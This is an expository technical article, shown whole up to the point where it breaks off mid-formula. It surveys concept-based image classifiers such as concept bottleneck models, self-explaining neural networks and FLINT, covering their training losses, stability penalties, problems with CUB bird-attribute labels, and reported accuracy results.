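# Concept bottleneck models and jointly learned concept interpreters in image classification

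## Concepts in image classifiers and the two ways to use them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most are now deep neural networks trained on labelled examples, and they give no reasons for their decisions that a person could check. Concept-based classifiers try to supply such reasons. In this literature, a concept is a property of an image, such as "striped wing", that a model represents by a number and that its designers intend people to understand. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have labelled in advance, then predicts the class from those values alone. Other systems keep an ordinary classifier (the predictor) and add a second network (the interpreter), which finds its own concepts and uses them to reproduce the predictor's decisions. *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi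 and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) introduced FLINT, which trains the predictor and interpreter together.

An ordinary network might receive a photograph of a woodpecker as a grid of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, about 268,000 numbers, and output 200 scores, one for each species on its list. A concept-based network also outputs values for concepts, such as 0.9 for "red head" and 0.1 for "striped wing". A birdwatcher can look at the bird and dispute the 0.9. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the paper that gave those models their name, uses a medical example in which a radiologist faced with a grade of "severe arthritis" may want to know whether the model found a bone spur, and whether the grade would change if it had not.

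### Layers, losses and linear classifiers

A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually passes each sum through a simple fixed function (one that sets negative values to zero, for instance) and hands the new list to the next layer. The layers between the pixels and the class scores are the hidden layers, and each number in such a layer is the output of one unit. The last step is usually a linear classifier. If the final hidden layer holds the values z₁ to zₖ, the score of a class is

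score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ + b

with a separate set of weights w and a separate constant b for every class. The highest score wins.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, name three conditions under which people can read a formula like this: the inputs correspond to things that someone has observed, each weight gives the size and direction of its input's contribution, and the contributions add up without interfering. For example, if z₁ stands for "red head" and has the value 0.9, and its weight for a woodpecker class is 2, then the red head adds 1.8 to that class's score. The last layer of almost any network meets the second and third conditions, but it doesn't automatically meet the first, because z₁ to zₖ are outputs of a hidden layer and nobody has observed them in the world.

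Training is what sets the weights. A loss is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples, and an optimisation procedure changes the weights in small steps to lower it. Designers who want something besides accuracy add penalty terms:

total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × penalty₁ + λ₂ × penalty₂ + …

The designers choose each λ, which determines how much accuracy the network may lose in training to reduce the corresponding penalty. Researchers in this field impose most of their requirements for concepts either by adding a term to this sum or by restricting which parts of the network connect to which.

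One common penalty uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers and a decoder approximately rebuilds the image from that list. The penalty is the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. Both FLINT and the self-explaining neural networks (SENN) of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attach a decoder to their concept values, so that the values have to retain information about the image beyond its class.

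### Why a hidden layer needs a constraint

Training with the classification loss alone does not favour hidden units that mean something to a person, because a linear classifier can undo any invertible linear mixing of its inputs. If the hidden values are a vector z and the classifier's weights are a matrix W, then replacing z with Az and W with WA⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every class score unchanged. A layer with one unit for "red head" and another for "striped wing" can therefore produce the same scores as a layer in which both units mix the two, and there are far more ways to mix the concepts than to separate them. This assumes that the earlier layers can produce the mixture, which they generally can in a deep network.

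Koh and colleagues trained networks on bird photographs, with a layer of 112 units just before the linear classifier. They trained one version with a penalty that pulled each unit towards one labelled bird attribute, and another without the penalty. The network trained without the penalty misclassified 17.5% of the test birds, compared with 19.9% for the network trained with it. Later models do better than these 2020 figures, but the comparison shows that the classifier didn't need its units to match named attributes.

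A readable architecture does not remove the problem either. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider a model with the same form as the linear formula above, except that a neural network computes new weights for each image. They argue that unless the weights are kept stable across similar images, the model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. Models that find their own concepts can also reach a degenerate solution. In some settings, Parekh and colleagues found that only one of FLINT's concepts was active for any given image, and each concept was tied to a single class. Such a layer repeats the class prediction under new labels without explaining it.

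### Explanation after training and explanation by design

An analyst can also use post-hoc explanation to look for concepts in an unconstrained network that has already been trained for accuracy. Most post-hoc methods mark the pixels that mattered for a decision, but concept-based methods often use a linear probe. For example, the analyst collects images with and without red heads, records the hidden-layer values for each, and trains a linear classifier on those values to separate the two groups. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the layer contains information about red heads that a weighted sum can extract.

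Post-hoc methods have the advantage of leaving the network and its accuracy unchanged. But Parekh and colleagues list common criticisms of them, which are that they take a lot of computation, lack robustness, and may be unfaithful, meaning that the explanation may not reflect what the prediction really depends on. Koh and colleagues also object that even if a probe finds "red head" perfectly, the classifier may not use that information, and that it is unclear how to change the hidden values to alter only that concept.

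They also found that probes predicted concepts rather poorly. On the bird photographs, linear probes on the ordinary network got 9.3% of concept values wrong on average, against 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since the bottleneck models had trained on exactly those concepts, and the bird probes read only one layer, close to the output. Still, the result shows that the concepts a person prefers may not be readily available in a network that wasn't trained to use them.

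The alternative is interpretability by design, which builds interpretability into the architecture or the loss before training. The risk with this approach is lower accuracy. FLINT supports both approaches. It mainly trains the predictor and interpreter together, but it can also freeze an existing classifier and train only an interpreter for it.

### The attribute classifiers of 2009

Researchers were building concepts into image classifiers before deep learning came to dominate image recognition. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 separate classifiers for describable traits such as "smiling", "wearing hat" and "wavy hair", each on at least 1,000 labelled faces. To decide whether two photographs showed the same person, a final classifier compared their trait scores without access to the pixels. This cut the previous best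 error rate on a standard benchmark of news-style face photographs by about 24%. Accuracy varied widely between traits, from 64% for wavy hair to 95% for smiling. Labels were the limiting factor. The team gathered over 125,000 of them from crowd workers in a month for less than $5,000, keeping only those on which three workers agreed.

The same paper has a second method that needs no trait labels. Its "simile" classifiers score how closely a region of a face resembles the same region in one of 60 reference people, which captures cues that are hard to describe briefly in words. The similes alone cut error by 26%, slightly more than the named traits did, and the two together cut it by 32%.

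Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used an attribute layer for a different purpose, recognising animals for which the system had no training images. A person describes the new animal by its attributes, and the system recognises it by using detectors trained on other animals to find those attributes in images. Their dataset covered 50 animal classes and 85 attributes in over 30,000 images.

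End-to-end networks, trained directly from pixels to classes, soon overtook such systems in accuracy. Koh and colleagues recount that this left an impression that one had to choose between accuracy and concepts. Their 2020 paper revived the concept-based approach with modern networks, and interest has grown quickly since. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 100 papers on bottleneck models in *What's in the Bottle?* and counted two from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

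### Two questions that sort the systems

Two distinctions separate the systems better than their names do. The first is whether the concepts are labelled, meaning fixed in advance with annotations, or learned by the model under constraints. The second is whether the prediction people use is computed from the concepts or the concepts are computed alongside it.

| System | Concepts | Route of the deployed prediction |
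|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | Labelled | Through the concepts |
| Multitask network (predicts concepts and class side by side) | Labelled | Beside the concepts |
| SENN | Learned | Through the concepts, with weights computed from the image |
| FLINT's predictor | Learned by the interpreter | Beside the concepts |
| FLINT's interpreter, deployed as the classifier | Learned | Through the concepts |

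Whether the class prediction depends on the predicted concepts matters most when someone wants to correct the model. In a bottleneck model, a user can change "red head" from 0.9 to 0 and recompute the species, but the same edit does nothing in a multitask network, because the class score doesn't depend on the concept output. Koh and colleagues' multitask network was nonetheless their most accurate on birds, with 16.2% error, so concept labels can evidently help a network classify even when it doesn't use its concept predictions to do so.

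SENN and FLINT don't quite fit the grid. SENN multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds the products, but a second network computes the weights directly from the image, so some information reaches the class prediction without passing through a concept value. FLINT appears twice because its users can deploy either the predictor or the interpreter. If they deploy the predictor, the interpreter's explanation is only as good as the match between the two networks, which share hidden layers but differ in their final parts. Parekh and colleagues concede that this arrangement cannot guarantee complete faithfulness, and note that users who prioritize faithfulness can use the interpreter as the classifier.

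Labelled concepts come with names, but someone has to annotate the images. A learned concept is an unnamed number, and a person has to work out afterwards what it stands for. One of the 180 concepts that FLINT learned from bird photographs is called "red-headed birds", but that name is the researchers' own interpretation of the pictures that activated it most strongly. Many recent bottleneck models replace the human annotators with a vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image. These scores can be misleading. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) give the example of CLIP's score for a cat's "tail", which rises even on photographs that show only the face.

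### The CUB birds and their labels

Much of the evidence about these systems comes from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB. It has two versions, both covering 200 species. The 2010 version has 6,033 photographs, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, and the 2011 version has 11,788, with the positions of 15 body parts marked. Accuracy figures from the two are not comparable, and the name "CUB-200" alone does not identify the version. Koh and colleagues and the FLINT team both used the 2011 version. Caltech warns on its download page that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, a large image collection. Both teams' bird networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have been trained on some of the test photographs.

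CUB is useful here because of its attributes. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues took 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups from an online guide to identifying birds; belly colour alone has 15 options. Crowd workers filled them in for every photograph. Wah and colleagues warned from the start that these annotations contain more error and personal judgement than species names do. Only one worker, not a bird expert, annotated each image's attributes, and where one worker saw a red belly, another might enter "rufous".

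Koh and colleagues handled this by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then dropped attributes that belonged to fewer than ten species, which left 112 of the 312. Most later work on bottleneck models uses this processed set. Cleaner labels are useful because label noise can greatly reduce species accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped labels for the 112 attributes before training. With 20% of the labels flipped, species accuracy fell from 74.3% to 50.4%. With 40% flipped, it fell to 4.0%, although the model still got 85% of the concepts right.

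After the vote, a label no longer describes the individual photograph. A bird whose legs are hidden behind a branch is still labelled "black legs", and a female may be labelled with the male's plumage. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the voted labels with the original annotations and found that they agree on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Agreement rose only to 84% when the comparison was restricted to annotations that workers had marked as definite, so hesitant annotators are not the main cause. This disagreement is systematic, unlike Park and colleagues' random flips. The voted labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a model that recognises the species can get them all right without using the bird's wings or legs. Koh and colleagues' concept error of about 3% is measured against these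 voted labels, and a model that exactly reproduced the original annotations would have had an error of around 18%.

Saralajew and colleagues also gave several standard classifiers the original per-image attribute annotations without the images, and the best classifier identified the correct species 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. A model that sees the image could exceed 37.5% using only the named attributes, because the annotations are noisy and a photograph can show degrees of redness that a yes-or-no label discards. But these factors seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points, which gives reason to suspect that the concept values in those models carry information about the species beyond the attributes they are named for.

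## Self-explaining neural networks: concepts learned without labels

The CUB attributes came from a birding guide and paid crowd annotators, and most image collections have no comparable labels. The self-explaining neural network (SENN) learns its concepts from only images and class labels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published it in 2018, two years before Koh and colleagues named the concept bottleneck model, and several later models adopt its requirements for a concept.

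### From linear regression to SENN

The starting point is linear regression, which uses the same kind of weighted sum as a linear classifier. People can read such a sum, but one fixed set of weights is too rigid for images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore let a neural network compute the weights, written θ, afresh for each input x (they leave out the constant):

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

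Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, relate SENN to a much older idea in statistics, the varying-coefficient models of Hastie and Tibshirani, in which the weights change smoothly with other variables. They also note that such a model is only locally interpretable. The weights for one image hold for that image and its close neighbours, so no single table of weights describes the whole classifier.

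The next step replaces pixels with concepts, because nobody wants an explanation that consists of thousands of pixel weights. A second network, h, turns the image into a small number k of concept values:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each class has its own set of weights, and the explanation of a prediction is the list of concept values with their weights for the predicted class. The general definition allows other ways of combining the products, as long as each contribution stays separate and keeps its sign, but all the published experiments use a sum. The definition also allows h(x) = x, which skips concept learning and uses the raw inputs as the "concepts", and much of the evidence for SENN comes from models of this kind.

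### Three requirements for a concept

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for fidelity, diversity and grounding.

Fidelity means the concept values preserve the relevant information about the image. The network h is the encoder of an autoencoder, and the reconstruction penalty enforces fidelity.

Diversity means that a few non-overlapping concepts are enough to represent an image. Self-explaining neural networks encourage it through sparsity, pushing concept values towards zero so that only a few are active at once. This is a rather indirect way to prevent overlap, since a common sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values, is the same for one concept at 0.8 as for two identical concepts at 0.4 each.

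Grounding means that a person can understand the concept immediately, and nothing in the training enforces it. After training, the researchers display the few images that give a concept its highest values, and the viewer has to work out what they have in common. Such a display can be made for any unit of any network, including units that mean nothing. As alternatives, the paper mentions synthesising an image that activates only one concept and inspecting the filters behind a concept, but it leaves both for future work.

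The loss that results is

total loss = classification loss + λ × stability penalty + ξ × reconstruction penalty

with no separate term for sparsity in the printed formula, and none for grounding.

Displays of this kind are hard to score, but *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) checks the concepts of a SENN trained on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. It compares the SENN's five concepts with four human-defined ones: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. One SENN concept corresponded well to vertical lines (a correlation of 0.71), another to horizontal lines and a third to loops. The other two had no good match. They might represent something outside these four, but two unexplained concepts out of five is a lot for such a simple dataset.

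### The stability penalty

To keep the weights stable across similar images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want them to change slowly relative to the concept values. Formally, around every image x₀ there should be a neighbourhood and a constant L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where the double bars measure the size of a list of numbers. L may differ from one image to another, so the condition is purely local.

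To turn this into something trainable, they consider what would happen if the weights really were constants. The score would then depend on the image only through the concept values, and the chain rule of calculus would give

∇f(x) = θᵀ J(x)

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes with each pixel. The Jacobian J(x) is a table with a row for each concept and a column for each pixel, and its entries are the rates at which the concept values change. The penalty is the amount by which the real model departs from this equation:

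stability penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

The product rule shows what that quantity is. Differentiating the sum of the θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) gives two groups of terms, one in which the concept values change and the weights stay put, and one in which the weights change. The first group is exactly θ(x)ᵀ J(x). Subtracting it leaves

stability penalty = ‖h₁(x)∇θ₁(x) + … + hₖ(x)∇θₖ(x)‖

which is the part of the score's movement that comes from moving weights. When it is zero, a tiny change to the image affects the score only through the concept values, at the rates θᵢ(x). This is what it means for the model to be locally linear in its concepts.

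Take a SENN with two concepts, a diagonal stroke and a closed loop, and an image of a 7 (the numbers are invented).

| Concept | Value | Weight for "7" | Contribution | Weight for "9" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.15 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Score | | | 1.65 | | 0.70 |

The model answers "7", mainly because of the diagonal stroke. Now darken one pixel that helps to close a loop. Suppose the loop value rises by 1 per unit of darkness and the stroke value doesn't change. According to the table, the score for "7" should fall at a rate of 1.5. But suppose the weights react to the pixel as well, with the stroke weight falling at a rate of 6 and the loop weight rising at a rate of 5. The true rate of change is then

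−1.5 + 0.9 × (−6) + 0.1 × 5 = −6.4

and this pixel's entry in the penalty is the difference, 4.9. Over three quarters of the effect comes from the weights, and the explanation doesn't show it. If the pixel darkens by 0.1, the score drops to 1.06, although the table implies 1.50. Training with the penalty pushes such differences towards zero across all pixels.

The penalty is only a proxy for the condition on the weights. If the stroke weight fell at a rate of 1 while the loop weight rose at a rate of 9, the effects would cancel (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9) and the penalty would be zero, even though the loop weight was changing fast. The weight of a concept whose value is zero can also change without affecting the penalty.

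### What the 2018 experiments measured

The experiments covered MNIST, COMPAS (ProPublica's data on a commercial algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending), and small tabular benchmarks from the UCI repository. A supplement adds CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The UCI and COMPAS inputs are already meaningful columns, so the models for those datasets used h(x) = x and learned no concepts.

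On MNIST, SENN reached 99.11% accuracy without the stability penalty and 98.7% at the heaviest setting, λ = 1. The penalty therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but MNIST is an easy test. On COMPAS, SENN scored 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered on par for networks of that size.

They assessed intelligibility by looking at the displays, without a user study. In one MNIST model, the third concept seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, as in a 7, and the fourth to stylised 2s. The CIFAR-10 concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. One explanation suggested that the model had mistaken a deer for a ship because of the blue background. This helps diagnose the mistake, but it also suggests that the concepts differed from the parts of animals and ships that a person would name.

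To test faithfulness, meaning whether the weights indicate real importance, the researchers removed one concept or input at a time, recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, and correlated these drops with the weights. They compared SENN with LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc methods that score the importance of each input, on the UCI data, and also ran the test on MNIST with learned concepts. They report the correlations in plots, without numbers in the text. In SENN, "removing" a concept means setting its weight to zero, which subtracts exactly θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) from the class score. The test therefore comes close to checking SENN's own arithmetic, and a good result gives little evidence about whether the concept value, as opposed to its weight, carried the information.

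For the more demanding stability test, the researchers searched near each input for the point that maximised the change in the explanation divided by the change in the concept values (or in the raw inputs, for the other methods). SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than the other methods. Because SENN is differentiable, the researchers could use gradients to search for its worst case, while they allowed only 40 trial evaluations for LIME and 200 for the other post-hoc methods. This should have favoured the other methods, since a weaker search tends to miss the worst cases. However, the comparison is flawed on MNIST because dividing by the change in concept values makes SENN look more stable when those values change sharply between nearby inputs.

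Raising λ generally made explanations more stable but predictions less accurate on COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, although a moderate penalty often improved accuracy slightly. In one COMPAS example, two people differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American, and the model trained with the penalty produced more consistent explanations for them than the model trained without it.

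### The weights see the whole image

The main objection to SENN is that the network that computes θ(x) receives the full image, so it can infer the class by itself and output weights that produce the right score, whatever the concept values are.

This is easy to show. Take any classifier with class score s(x), and any concept values that are not all zero. Set

θᵢ(x) = s(x)hᵢ(x) / (h₁(x)² + … + hₖ(x)²)

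and the sum of the products θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) is exactly s(x). With the concept values 0.9 and 0.1 from the example, weights of 3.29 and 0.37 give a score of 3, and the same weights with a minus sign give −3. So every classifier can be written in SENN's form with practically any set of concepts, and the form alone guarantees nothing about what the decision depends on.

The two penalties narrow this freedom without removing it. The reconstruction penalty forces the concept values to describe the image, but it doesn't force the classification to use them. The stability penalty acts only near the training images, so weights that are constant around each 7 and each 9, and change somewhere in between, satisfy it while still encoding the class. This is a practical concern in the experiments. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola state that they rely mainly on the weight network θ for modelling capacity. On CIFAR-10,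 that network had five convolutional layers with up to 512 channels, while the concept network had two layers with 10 and 20 channels.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found incidental evidence for this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, using the original code, and searched for small changes to an image that would move its concept values towards those of a different digit while keeping the predicted class. In their main example, they altered a 9 so that its concept values were close to those of a 2. The model still classified it as a 9, and the weights hardly changed. They had expected the weights to respond as though the image were a 2, and said that the result needed further study. The result would make sense if the weights carry much of the information about the class. Across the test set, the altered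 images were typically closer in concept values to an image of another digit than unaltered images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

The search was set up to preserve the class, so it proves that such images exist and are easy to find, but not that SENN ignores its concepts on ordinary digits. It also shows that the stability penalty covers only half of the explanation, because nothing in the loss requires h(x) to be stable when the pixels change slightly. Keeping the weights constant doesn't solve this either. In the same paper, an attack on PrototypeDL, a network that classifies by distance to learned example images using constant weights, produced a 2 that the model labelled correctly but placed nearest to a 0.

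### Large images and C-SENN

The stability penalty also takes a lot of computation. The Jacobian has one column for each input value, which means 784 columns for an MNIST image and 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The usual software computes the Jacobian one row at a time, with a backward pass through the network for each concept. Because the penalty contains derivatives, training then has to differentiate a second time.

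Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, say that the Jacobian and the size of the decoder confine SENN to datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10, and report that the original could not run on their driving photographs. Their earlier model, M-SENN, computed the penalty with respect to the features of an intermediate layer rather than the far more numerous pixels. This makes the weights stable relative to those features, but the weights can still jump if changing a few pixels makes the features jump. M-SENN also replaced the decoder with a small network that predicts whether a set of concept values and a set of image features come from the same image.

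M-SENN's concepts were still hard to interpret, so C-SENN drops that judging network and uses contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing images. One loss makes the concept values of images with the same label more similar. A second loss compares each image with a copy in which white noise covers everything except detected objects. It rewards each concept for having similar values in both versions and penalises correlation between different concepts. Penalising correlation encourages diverse concepts much more directly than SENN's sparsity does.

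The test used 4,572 driving scenes, and each model had to predict whether the car could go forward, stop, turn right or turn left. C-SENN's average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.618. That is slightly above the 0.610 of a concept bottleneck model trained on 21 human-labelled concepts, which did better on "forward" and "left". M-SENN scored 0.539, and a network with no concept layer scored 0.367. C-SENN's concepts had little correlation with the 21 labelled ones. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that C-SENN's concepts could reveal new insights, such as attention to the right-hand side of objects before a right turn. But the low correlation could also mean that people don't use these concepts, and the paper has no user study to test this.

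In *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) got SENN to run on larger photographs with a pretrained network, and measured whether two images of the same class activate the same concepts. The overlap (shared concepts divided by all concepts active in either image) was 0.61 to 0.81 for SENN on digits, but only 0.21 to 0.31 on two collections of everyday objects. Their own model raised the overlap on the objects to between 0.47 and 0.71 by pulling each image's concept values towards a running average for its class. They call this grounding, but the word meant something different in SENN. They also used as many concepts as classes, and a model that gave each class its own single concept would get a perfect overlap score without explaining anything.

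### Models with fixed weights

One way to avoid any problems caused by image-dependent weights is to make the weights constant. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) do this in *Q-SENN* and still count the result as a self-explaining network. Every weight is +α, −α or zero, for a single number α, so a concept counts for a class, against it or not at all. Each class uses an average of five concepts from a pool of 50. Because the weights are constant, the stability penalty is exactly zero, so there is no Jacobian to compute, and the class scores depend on the image only through the 50 concept values.

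Training starts from an ordinary network. The procedure selects 50 of the network's features, computes the sparse weights, freezes them, and retrains the rest of the network so that the features adapt. It then repeats these steps. An extra loss penalises features of the same class for responding to the same region of the image. There is no decoder, and Norrenbrock and colleagues measure fidelity, SENN's first requirement, as classification accuracy, which changes the meaning of the term.

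With a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, Q-SENN reached 85.9% accuracy on the 2011 version of CUB, compared with 86.7% for the unconstrained network. On ImageNet, Q-SENN reached 74.3% and the unconstrained network 76.1%. Q-SENN did much better than the unconstrained network on a version of CUB whose backgrounds match the species during training but not during testing, scoring 67.3% against 39.4%, presumably because a model with so few connections has less capacity to learn the backgrounds.

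Fixed weights prevent the model from bypassing the concepts, but a concept can still become a detector for one class. Having fewer concepts than classes makes this less likely, because the classes have to share concepts. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured the problem by the share of a prediction that rests on its single largest concept. On CUB, this share was 30% for Q-SENN, which restricts weights to three values, and 47% when the weights could take any value. However, the restriction also lowered their score for how well the features match CUB's human-labelled attributes, from 3.1 to 2.2.

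Their next model, *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), gives every class exactly five concepts with a weight of 1 and sets all other weights to 0. It chooses the concepts by solving an optimisation problem in which no two classes may have the same five. Two similar classes can then differ in a single concept. The model separates the Shiny Cowbird from the Bronzed Cowbird by the red eye, as birdwatchers do. It distinguishes a Doberman from a Rottweiler only by the head and, as this explanation predicts, mistakes the Doberman for a Rottweiler when the head is out of view. On cropped CUB photographs, QPM scored 85.1%, compared with 84.7% for Q-SENN and 86.6% for the unconstrained network.

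The QPM paper does not measure the grounding of individual concepts, because this would need a dataset of everything a network might learn and because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Instead, it checks whether species with similar human annotations also share concepts in the model. On that measure, QPM scored 47.9% and Q-SENN 23.4%.

*CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) adds grounding to the training through a loss term meant to make features sparser and closer to human concepts. The model can also answer with a set of classes when the evidence is too weak to single out one. For example, given an image of a Bronzed Cowbird whose red eye is barely visible, it returns a group of black birds that includes the correct one. CHiQPM keeps about 99% of the accuracy of an unconstrained network.

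### Weights computed from the concepts

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, keep weights that vary with the image but restrict what each weight can depend on. In their model, LCBM, each concept has an on-or-off value and a list of 128 numbers describing how it appears in the image. A concept's weight depends only on its own list. This only partly repairs SENN's structural problem, because a network computes each list from features of the whole image, and 128 numbers are more than enough to encode the class.

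The extra capacity improves accuracy. With a ResNet-18 and 112 concepts on CUB, LCBM scored 60.5%, SENN 44.8% and an unconstrained network 68.0%. With a vision transformer, a stronger backbone, the scores were 78.1%, 70.0% and 78.7%, so the backbone accounted for much of SENN's deficit in the first test. LCBM's concepts also matched human labels better. When each learned concept was paired with its best-matching label on CUB, LCBM had an F1 score of 0.55 and SENN 0.41. De Santis and colleagues also found that SENN's concept values lost information about the image during training, despite the decoder meant to preserve it.

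The LCBM paper tested grounding on people, which the SENN and Q-SENN papers had not done. In a study with 72 participants, users picked out the image that didn't belong to a concept up to 25 percentage points more often with LCBM than with BotCL, another model that learns its concepts without labels. The study did not include SENN. Another test switched concepts on and off at random, and accuracy fell markedly on five of seven datasets. But switching a concept off also deletes its 128 numbers, so the test doesn't show whether the class information was in the on-or-off value or in those numbers.

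SENN's original loss is still used, for example in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025). Other recent work moves away from training the concepts and the classifier together. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) extracts concepts from image patches with a frozen, pretrained network, then classifies each image with a second network that operates on a graph of those concepts. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) argues that ordinary convolutional networks already have the structure of a self-explaining model, since they end by averaging their features and applying a linear classifier. If so, SENN and its successors differ from ordinary networks in their constraints on the concepts and weights, not in the formula.

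## Concept bottleneck models: prediction from labelled concepts

Unlike SENN, concept bottleneck models use annotated images to fix the meaning of each concept before training. Koh and colleagues build these meanings into both the architecture and the loss.

### The architecture

Each training example consists of an image x, its class y and a list c of k concept annotations. A network g turns the image into k predicted concept values, and a second network f turns those values into a class:

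predicted concepts: ĉ = g(x)

predicted class: ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

A concept loss trains each unit in the layer between g and f to match one annotated concept, and f computes the class with these units as its only input. Koh and colleagues convert an ordinary image classifier by resizing one of its layers to k units and adding the concept loss. New images don't need concept annotations at test time, because the model predicts the concepts itself.

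The loss trains each unit to predict its concept, but it does not prevent the unit's exact value from carrying other information about the image, a problem called leakage.

### Three ways to train the two networks

Let L_C be the concept loss, summed over the k concepts, and let L_Y be the class loss. Σ denotes a sum over the training images. Koh and colleagues compare three schemes.

Independent training fits the two networks separately:

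g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y)

Here f learns from the annotated concepts, although at test time it receives predicted ones.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then fits f to its output:

f minimises Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y)

Now f can adapt to g's mistakes. For example, if g often confuses red bellies with rufous ones, f can learn to give belly colour less weight.

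Joint training fits both networks at once:

f and g minimise Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c) ]

Joint training lets the class loss change the concept values. The weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to class errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a layer of k unlabelled units. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training, because the concept loss then takes priority in training g.

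Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best class accuracy on held-out images while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for their x-ray task and 0.01 for birds. The bird value is less extreme than it looks because the formula sums 112 concept losses for each bird and only 10 for each x-ray.

For a yes-or-no concept, g outputs a logit, an unbounded score that the sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes the logits rather than the probabilities as input, which matters later for intervention.

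### Accuracy on knees and birds

The x-ray task uses 36,369 observations of knees from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study. The model predicts a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts are radiologists' scores for bone spurs, hardening of the bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Koh and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for g and a small three-layer network for f. The bird task uses the 112 class-level attributes of CUB, with an Inception-v3 network for g and a single linear layer for f.

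The standard network in the comparison has the same layers but no concept loss. Errors on x-rays are root mean square errors, measured in grades for severity and in standard deviations for concepts. Errors on birds are percentages of wrong answers.

| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
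| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard, with linear probes for the concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |
| SENN, with linear probes for the concepts | – | – | 0.676 | – |

On x-rays, the bottleneck did not raise the error, and the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the standard network. The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. On birds, the bottleneck raised the error, but joint training removed most of that increase.

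The x-ray task suits a bottleneck unusually well because radiologists use these same features to assign the grade. Data preparation also helped by removing a distinction that a bottleneck would have failed to make. The study had recorded most of the features only for patients who reached grade 2 on the original five-level scale in at least one knee, and the researchers set them to zero for everyone else. The concepts then could not separate the two lowest grades, so the researchers merged those grades.

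Koh and colleagues also sketch a theoretical reason why a bottleneck can help. They assume that the concepts are a noisy linear function of d input values, and the target a noisy linear function of the k concepts. Excess error is the error beyond what noise makes unavoidable. With very many training examples,

excess error of the independent bottleneck / excess error of the standard model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

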